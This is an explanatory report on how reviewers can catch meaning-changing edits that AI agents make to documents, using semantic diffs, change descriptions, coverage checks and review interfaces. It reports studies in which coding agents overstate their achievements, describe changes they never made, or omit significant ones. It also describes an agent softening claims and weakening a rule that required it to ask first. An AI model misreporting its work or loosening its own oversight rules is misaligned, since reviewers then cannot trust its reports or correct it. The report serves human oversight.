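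The share of meaning-changing edits that a program would catch is hard to estimate from the published scores. Hedges make up a small share of the words in most texts, so a program could reach a correlation of 60 and still miss every "may". Lozano and colleagues advise against using their methods in real products for now. ZurichNLP's *Diff tool for natural language text*, a public demonstration of alignment and deletion, carries a similar warning.

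The scores could still help rank the marks in a plain diff. In the example, a tool could show "most" and "may" in a strong colour and the rest of the 16 marks faintly.

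## Automatic descriptions and checks of what changed

A tool that highlights words like "most" and "may" shows a reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to work out what happened to each claim. A language model can help by writing *change descriptions*, plain sentences about what an edit did to the content. These are much quicker to read than a word diff, but people may read them instead of the diff and miss whatever the descriptions leave out or get wrong.

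### From a diff to a list of changed claims

Software can produce the descriptions in four steps:

1. It pairs each passage of the approved version with the matching passage of the new one.
2. A language model splits both passages into separate claims.
3. The model compares the claims. A new claim can be the same as its old counterpart, stronger or weaker. An old claim with no counterpart is missing, and a claim that appears only in the new version is new.
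4. The model describes every difference, groups related ones and puts the most serious first.

For the passage about refusals, the first three steps should give this:

| Approved version | Agent's version | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused most harmful requests. | The model refused harmful requests. | Stronger |
| The team tested it only in English. | The team tested it only in English. | Same |
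| The model fails in long conversations. | The model may struggle in long conversations. | Weaker |

"Stronger" and "weaker" refer to the claims, not to the AI model tested. Claiming more refusals and claiming milder failures both make the model look better, so a reviewer is more likely to notice the slant if these changes are grouped together.

The table misses the third change. Both versions make the same claim about testing in English, so the comparison labels it "same", although the agent moved it into an opening "although" clause. To catch this, the second step has to record where each claim stood and whether it was in a main clause. The pipeline could then produce the following list, ranked for someone building a product around long conversations:

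- Softens the claim that the model "fails" in long conversations to "may struggle".
- Drops "most" from the claim that the model refused most harmful requests.
- Moves the caveat about English-only testing ahead of the claim about refusals, which makes it less prominent.

The judgements depend heavily on the model's instructions. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people revising AI-drafted narration for blind viewers, used a language model to classify revisions by their information content instead of their wording. It told the model to treat word choice and "reordering with the same content" as minor. A model following those instructions would probably treat the moved caveat as minor, and perhaps "may struggle" too.

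*Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for writing scientific manuscripts under human supervision, has stricter rules. A revision fails if it removes an uncertainty label without approval, changes the meaning of a result or restates an assumption as a fact. The system also records which claims changed, the reason for the revision and whether the manuscript's owner approved it.

*VersionRAG* (2025), a system for searching documents that exist in several versions, computes a line diff between each version and the next, then uses a language model to describe each difference. Because it compares only consecutive versions, the descriptions can miss gradual drift from the approved version.

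### ChangeSumm

*A Tale of Two Revisions* (Santosh, Modani and Saxena, 2024) introduced ChangeSumm, an early test of automatic descriptions of edits. It contains two versions of 45 scientific papers, the one submitted for review and the final one. Freelancers sorted each paper's edits into themes, such as the details of a new dataset, and wrote a summary of each theme with links to the edits it covers. The papers averaged 75 edits and 14.5 themes each.

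When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 received the two versions as plain text, they reported insertions and deletions of sentences that were identical in both. Santosh and colleagues therefore had a program find the edits first and mark them in the text with numbered tags. They also split the task into two stages. In the first, the model describes each edit separately. In the second, it sorts the descriptions into themes and lists the edit numbers for each theme. The table shows coverage, the share of edits that the model assigned to at least one theme:

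| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Themes directly from the marked edits | 91% | 73% |
| Descriptions, then themes, in one request | 94% | 72% |
| Descriptions and themes in separate requests | 96% | 85% |
| Separate requests, with similar edits batched together | 93% | 79% |

Even at 96% coverage, GPT-4 would leave out three of the 75 edits in an average pair. Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy. One author had only added a hyphen to "crossmodal", but the model summarized the whole method described in that sentence, as if the method had changed. Another summary put 19 edits under a single theme, which is too many for a reader to check.

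One of the researchers rated the summaries of five pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4's summaries scored 2.8 with the simplest method in the table and 3.4 with the last one, but GPT-3.5's score fell from 2 to 1.4. GPT-3.5 had given many edits their own theme, so the reader again got a long list.

To save the freelancers time, software grouped likely spelling and grammar corrections as surface edits, partly by counting how many letters had changed. The freelancers could overrule it. A review tool should avoid this shortcut, because "not ready for release" and "now ready for release" have opposite meanings but differ by one letter.

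Nobody seems to have published ChangeSumm results for current models. Lan and colleagues report that later systems, which also use the type and purpose of each edit, write summaries that resemble human ones, but that coverage, factual accuracy and coherence remain unsolved problems for large documents. Several of the 2026 studies address the narrower task of checking individual changes or claims against the original text or a record of the facts.

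### Checks that reject changes of meaning

*Science or Slop?* (Lee et al., 2026) used this kind of check while repairing AI-generated papers. One model revises the paper. In a separate step, a model compares every changed paragraph with the previous version, the original paper and the experiment's records, and restores the old paragraph if those sources don't support the new one. Without the review step, 23% of revision rounds broke a safeguard, such as the protection of reported numbers and citations, compared with none for the full system.

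Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, give more detail on how well such checks work, although this was not their main subject. They studied whether programs that predict if a conference will accept a paper agree on which rewrites improve it. They therefore needed rewrites that changed a paper's presentation but not its content.

In a pilot, none of the 28 generated rewrites of whole papers passed the checks. The rewrites changed hedges, qualifications about novelty, and the distinction between what the authors intended and what they achieved.

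Yang and Wang then switched to rewriting one paragraph at a time, and about 70% of the rewrites passed. This makes the pilot less surprising, since one bad paragraph is enough to fail a whole paper. If a paper had 30 rewritten paragraphs, each with an independent 70% chance of passing, the chance that all of them passed would be

0.7³⁰ ≈ 0.00002

A single verdict on a whole document is of little use to a reviewer. Separate verdicts let the reviewer keep the good edits and reject the rest.

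Each rewritten paragraph had to pass two checks. First, a program checked whether the numbers, equations, citations, cross-references, headings and tables were the same. Then GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, judged whether the claims had kept their strength, scope and attribution. In one experiment, 90.9% of 4,712 rewrites passed the first check, but only 70.5% passed both. So GPT-6.1-Sol judged that about a fifth of the rewrites had changed the content even though they passed the first check. The model that wrote them, also from OpenAI, had instructions to keep every hedge exactly as it was.

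Yang and Wang tested GPT-6.1-Sol by planting 20 changes to claims, hedges, attributions or aims, without altering any numbers. It rejected all 20. This is encouraging, but a checker that misses one such change in ten would still have a 12% chance of catching all 20 (0.9²⁰). Planted changes may also be easier to spot than the ones a model makes by accident.

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from another company, rechecked 1,323 items and agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol on 86.6% of them. In most disagreements, GPT-6.1-Sol was stricter. But Claude rejected 30 of the 1,002 items that GPT-6.1-Sol had passed. One of the researchers examined these 30 and found 13 invalid and one uncertain. Eight of the 13 had changed a claim or its strength. The comparison can't reveal errors that both models missed.

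The same researcher also judged 99 items that had passed the checks, without seeing the models' verdicts. All 20 single rewrites and all 59 combinations of rewrites were valid. The other 20 items were deletions, each meant to remove one experimental result. Six were invalid because they left behind problems such as an empty heading or a count of experiments that no longer matched. GPT-6.1-Sol missed these problems even though it had the whole paper, so a deletion probably needs a closer check of the surrounding text than a rewording does.

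Edits that are harmless on their own can also cause problems when combined. Of 708 combinations of approved rewrites, 25 failed when GPT-6.1-Sol judged the whole paper.

Yang and Wang allowed the writer to change emphasis and to reorder sentences within a paragraph. The moved caveat about English would probably have passed their checks, so a review tool that used their rules would also need a check for changes in emphasis.

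### Descriptions by the agent and by a second model

The easiest way to describe changes is to have the agent explain its own edits. It has the user's request and some record of why it made each edit. But if an agent replaces "fails" with "may struggle" and treats this as a smoother wording, it will probably describe the change as smoothing and not mention that the claim is now weaker.

Most of the evidence on agents' descriptions of their own changes comes from programming. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) studied 23,247 sets of code changes that agents had proposed and described. Only 1.7% of the descriptions clearly failed to match the changes, though the rate ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% depending on the agent. Among 432 partly or wholly wrong descriptions that people classified, 45.4% claimed changes that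 the agent had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes.

The 1.7% is probably too low. It comes from an automatic score based on clues such as the length of the description and the types of file it mentions, and this score detected only 55% of the mismatches in a sample that people had labelled. It would easily miss a description that failed to mention a softened claim.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable to the agents. It found that their descriptions matched their changes slightly more closely than human programmers' descriptions did. But it measured the match using embeddings, and when Gong and colleagues used a different embedding model to detect mismatches, more than 90% of its alarms were false.

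Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked reports claim by claim and found far more errors. Of 435 reports that coding agents had written about their own work, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, while in only 4% it had misreported an action, such as whether it had made a particular change.

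That split partly reflects which errors users notice. Still, it suggests that a reviewer can trust "I replaced 'fails' with 'may struggle'" more than "I improved the flow without changing the meaning". The second is a claim of success that the agent may never have checked.

A second model can catch most of these errors if it has good instructions. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they told it to compare each claim with the record of the agent's work, using a list of common errors, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A checklist similarly helped Kaliutau's model judges.

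*AutoSupervision* (Li, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an editor's account of the changes adds to the revised text. Its cases come from a scientific journal whose authors explain in writing how they addressed each of the reviewers' concerns. GPT-5.5 had to decide whether the authors had addressed each concern and point to the evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.24 with only the explanation, 0.39 with only the revised paper and 0.46 with both. The explanation was useful mostly as a supplement to the paper.

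The best model in that test, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 0.50. The models did not have the earlier version of the paper, and having it would probably have made the task easier. GPT-5.5 helped produce the reference answers, so small differences in the scores mean little.

None of these studies asked an editing agent and a second model to describe the same edits to a document, so they don't compare the two directly. The results seem to favour using both, for different purposes. The agent can explain why it made an edit, while a separate model uses only the original and edited texts to describe what changed. The separate model should write its description before it sees the agent's account, because the account could influence what it writes.

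It probably also helps if the second model comes from a different company. A new session of the same model has no record of the agent's conversation, but it may well treat the same changes as merely stylistic. In Yang and Wang's study, Claude caught errors that a checker from the same company as the writer had missed. This is only suggestive, because the study did not include a second checker from that company for comparison.

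### The coverage check

A description can be accurate and still leave out the change that matters. Yang and colleagues point out that if developers reward agents only for avoiding false claims, the agents may learn to report less. Instructions can help. *WordInferBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit Word documents, uses prompts that tell GPT-5.2 to describe every change on a list. But a model may not follow instructions, so a program should compare the descriptions with the raw diff, which contains every change.

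The program gives each changed span of text a number, and every description has to list the numbers of the spans it explains. If D is the set of changed spans and C₁ to Cₙ are the sets covered by the n descriptions, then

coverage = |D ∩ (C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)| / |D|

The program shows the reviewer any span that no description covers.

The result depends on the size of the spans. ChangeSumm treats each changed sentence as one edit. The passage about refusals has two sentences, so one description of the moved caveat and one of the softened claim would reach 100%. If the program instead sets the moved text aside and counts single words, the deleted "most" shows up as unexplained. The program should also number each move as its own span, since otherwise the moved caveat would not need a description.

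The same check can run in the other direction. If every description has to quote the old and new words, a program can check whether those words are in the diff. This would catch many descriptions of changes the agent never made, which were the most common fault in Gong and colleagues' sample.

A vague description can defeat the check, because attaching "Improves the flow" to every span gives a coverage of 100%. One defence is to limit each description to a few spans, except for identical replacements such as a product's new name. Santosh and colleagues suggest, as future work, measuring how likely a model is to produce the revised text from the description. In practice, a second model could receive the approved version and the descriptions, and try to reproduce the agent's edits. Nothing in "Improves the flow" indicates that "most" should be deleted, so the second model's version would differ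 from the agent's there. This would take more computation than counting spans, and it seems to be untested for changes of meaning.

A coverage check also misses a sentence whose meaning changed because someone edited a definition on another page, since the diff doesn't mark that sentence. Nor does it show that a description is correct. The description "Replaces 'fails' with the more natural 'may struggle'" covers the right span and quotes the right words, but it would mislead a reviewer who relied on it.

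## How to show prose edits to a reviewer and ask for a decision

Once software has found and described the edits, a reviewer still has to look at them and decide which to keep. The interface can hide a word that changes the meaning, and a button that accepts every edit at once makes it easy to skip the decision.

### InkSync

People who edit with a chatbot often get back a complete new draft and have to find the changes themselves. In a survey of 64 US professionals by Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, 17% said they copied the chatbot's version in full. The researchers built an alternative called InkSync, a text editor in which a language model proposes small edits inside the user's own document. (Laban later led the DELEGATE-52 study of repeated edits.)

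Each proposed edit contains the exact old text, its replacement, and a label for whether the replacement adds information. If the old text doesn't occur in the document, the program discards the edit. Otherwise it underlines the passage and colours the deleted and inserted words. The user can accept or dismiss each edit, or click "Accept All" for the edits from the chat. The model has instructions to avoid rewriting whole paragraphs and to include a few surrounding words with each edit, so that a correction of "a trip too Paris" shows the phrase and not just "too" becoming "to".

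InkSync deals with false information in three stages:

1. *Warn.* If an edit adds information, the menu for accepting it says that the information is unverified.
2. *Verify.* The user can ask for suggested web searches, run them, and mark the edit as verified, incorrect or unsure.
3. *Audit.* Later, the user or a colleague can open a read-only view that highlights all the text from accepted suggestions, in yellow if it added information and in grey if it did not.

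A model can give this warning without verifying facts. For example, it may be able to detect that the author never mentioned a restaurant even if it can't verify that the restaurant exists. Laban and colleagues labelled 200 edits by hand without seeing the model's labels, and their labels matched the model's for 97.5% of the edits.

#### The two user studies

In the first study, 52 people customised sales emails for an invented travel agency, with five minutes per email. Each person tried three of six versions of the editor. The most useful comparison is between an ordinary chat window beside the document and the same chat with its edits placed in the text. With edits in the text, the number of personal recommendations per email was slightly higher (5.5 against 4.3) and the number of typos and informal phrases was slightly lower (11.6 against 12.8), but neither difference was statistically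 significant. People worked faster with edits in the text, and they rated the ease of integrating suggestions 4.3 on a five-point scale, against 3.2 for the ordinary chat.

The chat tools also introduced false claims. Major factual errors, such as recommending a zoo that had closed years earlier, appeared in 14.8% of the emails written with a chat tool and 6% of those written without one. This study did not include the warnings.

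The second study tested the warnings on 35 people. The researchers instructed the model to put subtle errors into about half of its suggestions, and chose destinations Americans were less likely to know (Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia). Each participant edited one email without the warnings and one with both the warnings and suggested searches, then audited an email from the editing stage.

Participants kept out 23.4% of the false suggestions without the warnings and 43.5% with them. When an audit followed, they kept out or flagged 73%. Each verification took 44 seconds on average.

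The paper's introduction overstates the result as a 44% reduction in the number of inaccurate edits accepted. That number fell from 2.3 to 1.7 per email, or about 26%. Even with the warning system, participants accepted more than half of the false suggestions. The two editing tasks also seem to have come in a fixed order, so some of the improvement may be due to practice or growing suspicion.

#### What InkSync would miss

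InkSync would probably not warn about any of the three changes in the passage about refusals. Dropping "most" and moving the caveat add no information. InkSync also instructs the model that rephrasing a fact already in the document adds no information, and the model could easily classify "may struggle" as rephrasing. The audit view highlights only text that came from the model, so it would not show that "most" was dropped either.

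A version for reviewing reports would need a second label, for edits that change how strong or broad a claim is. A separate model should probably assign this label, as with change descriptions. The verification link would also have to open the test results instead of a web search, which can't settle whether the tested model "fails" in long conversations.

### What later systems have added

*PaperDebugger* (2025) works inside Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. It shows the text before and after each suggested edit and gives a reason for it, and the author applies the edit with one click. A reason can help a reviewer understand an edit, but it can also make a poor edit more persuasive.

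The research lab Ink & Switch built an experimental editor called Patchwork. The lab's *Tenfold* describes a Patchwork demonstration in which an AI bot that enforces a style guide puts its changes on a *branch*, a parallel copy of the document. People can merge all or part of the branch, and the document's history then shows which edits came from the bot. The approved version doesn't change until somebody merges the bot's work.

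*TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long documents that lets the user rewrite a suggestion before accepting it. The diff then updates to compare the original with the user's wording. This is useful when neither the original nor the suggestion is right. A reviewer who knows that the team saw only two long conversations go wrong could replace "may struggle" with "failed in two long conversations".

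A label showing who wrote what can disappear once text is in the document. In a two-month trial of TreeWriter, one participant found it hard to tell human from AI writing in sections that colleagues had worked on. In the prototype from *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), a writer saves any AI output they used, and a side panel shows how similar their own draft is to it.

Software that sorts edits will sometimes make mistakes, so reviewers need a way to correct it. *ProofDiff* (2026), a tool for comparing mathematical proofs, lets reviewers reject the software's matches between two proofs, add their own, or restore rejected ones, and it keeps the original automatic output available. A tool for prose could do the same, so that when a reviewer moves an edit out of the "cosmetic" group, the tool keeps a record of the mistake.

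### What each display shows and hides

| Display | What it shows well | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Marks within the text | The exact words that changed, in place | How either version reads as a whole |
| Two columns | How each version reads | Small differences, unless they are also marked |
| New text, with deletions shown on hover | How the new version reads | Removed words, such as "most" |
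| Counts of added and deleted text per section | Where the most text changed | Small edits with large effects |
| Summary bar | Where in the document the edits are | What the edits did |
| Colour by difference in meaning | Words that a program considers important | Changes with no word to colour, such as a moved caveat |
| Filter by kind of change | All edits of one kind, such as changed duties | Edits with the wrong label |

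Ink & Switch tried several ways of showing edits in Patchwork. In the full document, a small symbol marked each deletion, and the reader could hover over it to see the removed text. Another version put replaced text in the right margin, where comments usually go. For an overview, the team tried counts for each section, a horizontal bar with the section headings above it, and circles whose size showed how much text had changed. A few new paragraphs in a row appeared as one large circle, with the small edits around it.

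The team preferred the hidden deletions and the bar, which they found most helpful in longer documents. They build writing tools themselves and do not report testing the displays on anyone else. Hiding deletions makes a page much more pleasant to read but is a poor choice for checking an agent's work. In the example, the word "most" would shrink to a symbol, and a reviewer who didn't hover over it would read a fluent sentence in which the model refused harmful requests. InkSync's optional hover view has the opposite fault, because it leaves the old text on the page and hides the replacement until the user points at it.

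TreeWriter shows the original in the left column and a marked-up version with the proposed changes in the right. This layout seems well suited to reviewing the moved caveat, since the reviewer can read the original paragraph without marks and notice where its emphasis falls. A clean copy of the new version would also help.

Zhang and colleagues compared TreeWriter with Google Docs and its Gemini assistant in a study of 12 students. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their control over edits at 5.0 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. While using Google Docs, one student asked whether an external diff tool was allowed. Another noticed that TreeWriter's AI had turned a point about plagiarism into one about cheating, a change a reviewer should catch. But TreeWriter also organises a document as a tree of outlines and text, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the two columns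 contributed. Many participants said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though the system made them confirm each one.

Two columns can also show diagrams instead of text. *LLM-Assisted Workflow for Structural Difference Visualization in Evolving Software Requirements* (McFarland and Yue, 2026) turns each version of a requirements document into a diagram of things and the relations between them, with matching items in similar positions on both sides. A missing requirement should then leave a visible gap. But the diagram can only show what the LLM extracts from the text, and "the model refused most harmful requests" could easily produce the same diagram if "most" were deleted.

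Colouring words by how much their meaning differs might help reviewers less than designers hope, even if the software always highlighted the right words. *QE4PE* (2025) tested a related kind of highlighting, which marked passages likely to contain errors, on professionals who correct machine translations. Highlights made by people brought only limited gains over those made by software, and the editors perceived the two much alike. The effect of highlighting on speed and quality depended on the subject, the language and how fast the editor worked. *QE4PE* suggests pairing highlights with proposed corrections that explain them. For an agent's edits, that would mean putting a description next to each coloured word.

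Filters suit reviewers with a narrow job, such as a lawyer who wants to see every change to a duty. They depend on correct labels, though. If an edit that moves a caveat is mislabeled as "clarity", a filter that hides clarity edits would hide it too.

None of these studies compared different displays of the same edits to find out which one helped people catch the most changes of meaning. The user studies compared whole systems or measured other things, such as speed or a feeling of control.

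### A display that puts changes of meaning first

Suppose that the agent made its three changes to the passage about refusals and also 12 cosmetic edits elsewhere in the report. A review screen could look like this:

> **3 changes of meaning, 12 cosmetic edits**
>
> 1. Softens a claim. Old: "It **fails** in long conversations." New: "It **may struggle** in long conversations."
> 2. Drops a quantity. Old: "refused **most** harmful requests". New: "refused harmful requests".
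> 3. Moves a caveat. "We tested it only in English" came after the claim about refusals. It now comes before it, in an "although" clause.
>
> *For each change: keep the old wording, accept the new wording, or write another version.*
>
> ▸ 12 cosmetic edits: 8 punctuation, 3 spelling, 1 word order
>
> ▸ Full word diff against the approved version

Clicking an item would open both versions of the paragraph side by side, so the reviewer can judge the emphasis. Changed words that the coverage check flags go at the top of the list.

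Few words on the screen are bold, which should help them stand out, as italic words did in the reading experiments. The reviewer can accept the cosmetic edits as a group, but has no button for accepting the changes of meaning together.

This display is untested. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026) proposes semantic diffs for teachers who build classroom apps with AI, but it too presents its design as an illustration, not as evidence that the interface would help.

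### Wrongly folded edits

The greatest danger in this display is that the software will put a change of meaning in the collapsed line of cosmetic edits, where the reviewer will probably never see it.

Let h be the share of meaning-changing edits that the software puts in the main list, a the share of those that the reviewer then catches, and b the share that the same reviewer would catch in the full diff. If the reviewer never opens the folded edits, folding increases the total number caught when

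h × a > b

Suppose the reviewer would catch 60% of the changes in a long diff and 80% in a short list. If the software lists 90% of the changes, the reviewer catches 72% of all changes, so folding helps. If it lists only 70%, the reviewer catches 56%, and the plain diff is better. Nobody has good figures for a or b in prose, so a company that adopts such a tool is partly guessing.

The formula also ignores an important difference between the two kinds of error. A tired reviewer misses different things on different days, but software that classes moved caveats as cosmetic will hide every one of them in every report. The "cosmetic" label also reassures reviewers that the changes are harmless.

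One precaution is to fade the less important marks instead of hiding them, although this leaves the page cluttered. Another is to fold only edits that fit narrow rules. For example, the software could always list deleted or moved clauses and edits that touch numbers, quantities, negations or words such as "may" and "shall", however a language model rates them. The list would contain more false alarms, but most would take only a few seconds to dismiss.

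The display can also show the reviewer a few folded edits picked at random. Suppose a report has 100 edits, 10 of which change the meaning, and the software lists 90% of those 10 and 10% of the other 90. It then lists 18 edits and folds 82, one of which changes the meaning. If the reviewer opens 10 of the 82 at random, the chance of seeing the missed edit is only about 12%. Over 20 such reports, the chance of seeing at least one missed edit is about 93%. Random checks therefore do little to protect any one report, but they would fairly soon reveal that the software misses changes of meaning, provided the reviewer recognises a missed edit when it appears.

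### Accept-all buttons and written reasons

Even a reviewer who sees every change may approve them all out of habit. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that manual review can become habitual. Writing assistants often encourage this habit. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports that commercial assistants typically return a long list of suggestions and then ask only whether to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the suggestions means judging and acting on each one.

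Tao and colleagues tested two remedies in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended irrelevant data, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, or proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal. The screen included the usual note that AI can make mistakes.

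The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of responding:

| How students responded | Accepted all eight | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose all, some or none (62 students) | 32% | no data | no data |
| Decided on each suggestion (65) | 31% | 65% | 81% |
| Decided on each and wrote a reason (64) | 16% | 41% | 86% |

The gaps in the first row are due to a software fault that stopped students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion.

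Separate decisions made almost no difference to how many students accepted everything, which is discouraging for tools that only split a large edit into smaller ones, each with its own "accept" button. Asking for a reason worked much better. It lowered acceptance of all four kinds of flawed suggestion. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, though not statistically significantly, so the students had not just become more negative. Fewer students also accepted everything, but this result was less certain (p = 0.068 compared with separate decisions alone).

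The written reasons were often shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some repeated the benefits described in the suggestion, such as better flow. That is a bad sign for reviewing an agent's work, because an agent asked for smoother prose can usually promise better flow. Students who rejected the invented theory often did so because it didn't fit their argument, and only 14 mentioned that it might be false.

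The experiment can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of the extra time it takes. Asking for a reason may also make students suspect that some suggestions are bad. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about everyday use. The comparison between the groups is more informative.

These suggestions were also advice that openly told the student what to add or change. An agent's edit from "fails" to "may struggle" isn't announced unless a tool flags it, and reviewers can't give a reason for accepting a change they haven't noticed. Asking for written reasons should therefore help most when a display has already shown reviewers the changes of meaning.

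Giving reasons also takes time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without, or about 37 and 15 seconds each. At those speeds, the 75 edits in an average pair of ChangeSumm papers would take 46 minutes with reasons and 19 without. It makes sense to ask for reasons only for the changes of meaning, which would take about two minutes for the three in the example.

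Reviewers would probably give better answers to a specific question than to a general request for a reason. Tao and colleagues suggest prompts about what to evaluate and what evidence to look for. For a softened claim, the screen could show the question "What result supports the new wording?" The agent had no new evidence about long conversations, so a reviewer would have no result to cite.

Reviewers may resist an interface that forces them to think. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which such interfaces reduced people's overreliance on AI, but people preferred less demanding ones, even though they did worse with them. A company that chooses its review screen by asking users which one they like may therefore pick one that leads to worse reviews.

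### Readable text

Reviewers also seem to change less when a text reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), 297 people with a background in computer science edited the abstracts of published papers. Some received the original abstract and others a version by GPT-4o, with extracts from the paper beside it. Participants could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted their edited abstract.

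When participants didn't know where the text came from, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones (roughly 245 against 310). They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, and people who found an abstract more readable edited it less and felt more confident about their edits. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones.

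Editors may have changed the AI abstracts less because the text needed less work, not because they were careless. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But the reviewers judged whether each abstract did justice to the research compared with the original, which is different from checking whether every claim kept qualifiers such as "most".

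Telling participants that an abstract came from AI did not make them edit it more. They edited an average of 211 characters when told and 245 when not, though the difference could be chance. Reviewers accepted 77% of the edited abstracts when participants knew the source, against 71% when they didn't, so people may have chosen their edits more carefully, but the evidence is weak. A label saying "written by AI" is probably not enough to make someone read closely.

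These participants were revising a whole abstract, not checking a list of edits. The result is still relevant to the example because the agent's task was to make the report read more smoothly, and in this study smoother writing was associated with lighter editing.

### Suggestions that require the reviewer to act

*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) goes further, proposing two designs for tools that can't finish an edit unless the writer takes part.

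In one design, the writer asks for a revision but types it themselves, while the tool suggests three possible next words or phrases, as a phone keyboard does. For example, a Wikipedia editor revising the introduction to an article about a book might see "revolutionized", "presents" and "is", and pick "presents" to avoid exaggerating. In the other design, the tool highlights places where an edit might help. Hovering over one shows a hint, and the writer makes any change by hand. In the team's document, the tool might highlight "fails" and hint at "struggles". Someone on the team would then have to type the softer word, which makes it much harder to soften the claim by accident.

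Arnold and Kim measure how much a tool leaves to the user with an *amplification ratio*:

amplification ratio = information in the system's output / information in the user's input

"Information" here means entropy, measured in bits. A choice between "accept" and "dismiss" carries at most one bit, so accepting 16 edits of similar size with one click makes the ratio about 16 times as high as accepting each with a separate click. Arnold and Kim expect that tools with low ratios can keep writers engaged.

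Tao and colleagues' experiment suggests that the ratio is an incomplete guide. Students who decided on each of the eight suggestions separately had to give more input than students who could decide on all eight with one click, yet nearly the same share accepted everything. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that a person can click or tap through suggestions without thinking about any of them. They have evaluated their designs only informally and found neither useful for larger revisions. A team using an agent to save time is unlikely to retype a 30-page report word by word.

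Sabouri and colleagues offer a possible compromise in PISTA, an AI agent for spreadsheets that pauses for review while it works. In an early trial with eight people, pausing after every small operation disrupted their work, but large batches were hard to check. PISTA therefore pauses only when it changes data or a calculation, or makes a choice that affects later steps. In a study of 16 people, participants caught errors that Sabouri and colleagues believe a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed.

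An agent that edits documents could make cosmetic edits freely, but stop before changing "fails" to "may struggle" and ask whether the team wants a weaker claim. The reviewer would then decide before the smoother sentence was on the page, when there is less reason to accept it. But the agent would ask only about edits it recognised as changes of meaning, so it could still move a caveat without asking.

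## Edits to documents that instruct AI systems

Some documents give instructions directly to a model, such as a *system prompt* (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it), an agent's memory file, or a list of rules for a coding project. The model acts on these texts every time it runs, often without anyone rereading them. By contrast, when an agent softens a sentence in a report, a person still reads the result and decides what to do about it.

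Suppose the team from the example keeps an instruction file for its editing agent, and asks the agent to tidy the file. One rule changes like this (the rule is invented):

> Before: Always ask the team before you change a sentence that reports a test result.
>
> After: Where appropriate, check with the team about changes to sentences that report test results.

This edit weakens a duty, as changing "shall" to "may" does in a contract, though many people would accept it as a more polite way to put the same rule. "Where appropriate" lets the agent decide when to ask, and without "before" it could make the change first and mention it afterwards. The old rule required the agent to ask before changing "fails" to "may struggle", but under the new one it could treat that change as a matter of style. A colleague might remember how the old rule worked, but a new session of the agent has only the new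 text.

A model can also change the meaning when it writes its own memory file. If a user once asks for a summary without caveats, and the model saves "prefers summaries without caveats", it has turned a single request into a standing instruction. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the latest version instructs models not to store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It also instructs them to distinguish what the user said from their own inferences.

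### Semantic Commit

A new instruction can also contradict old ones that nobody has touched. Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Commit*, built a tool that looks for such conflicts. It works on what they call *intent specifications*, which are readable lists of what a user wants from an AI system, such as project rules, stored memories or the design of a game. The process goes like this:

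1. The software extracts the main things and ideas from each passage in the list and links them in a network.
2. The user enters a new instruction and chooses either "Check for Conflicts", which only looks for problems, or "Make Change", which also proposes edits.
3. The software uses the network to find the passages most closely related to the instruction.
4. A language model decides whether each of these passages conflicts with the instruction. Clear conflicts appear in red and ambiguous ones in pink, and the user can hover over a passage to see the model's reasoning.
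5. If the user asked for changes, the model rewrites or deletes some passages and leaves others flagged. The user can undo or revise each change, ask for a different one, or edit the passage by hand.

In one demonstration, a user adds a rule that programmers should always "squash" their commits (combine several saved sets of changes into one). The tool flags an existing rule to keep each commit focused on a single change. Deleting the old rule seems unwise, but leaving it unchanged would confuse the agent, so a person has to decide how the project should handle commits.

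Some instructions affect so much that the tool asks a question first. For example, when a designer moves a game from Mars to Venus, the tool asks whether the sandstorms and the characters' backstories should change too.

#### How well it finds conflicts

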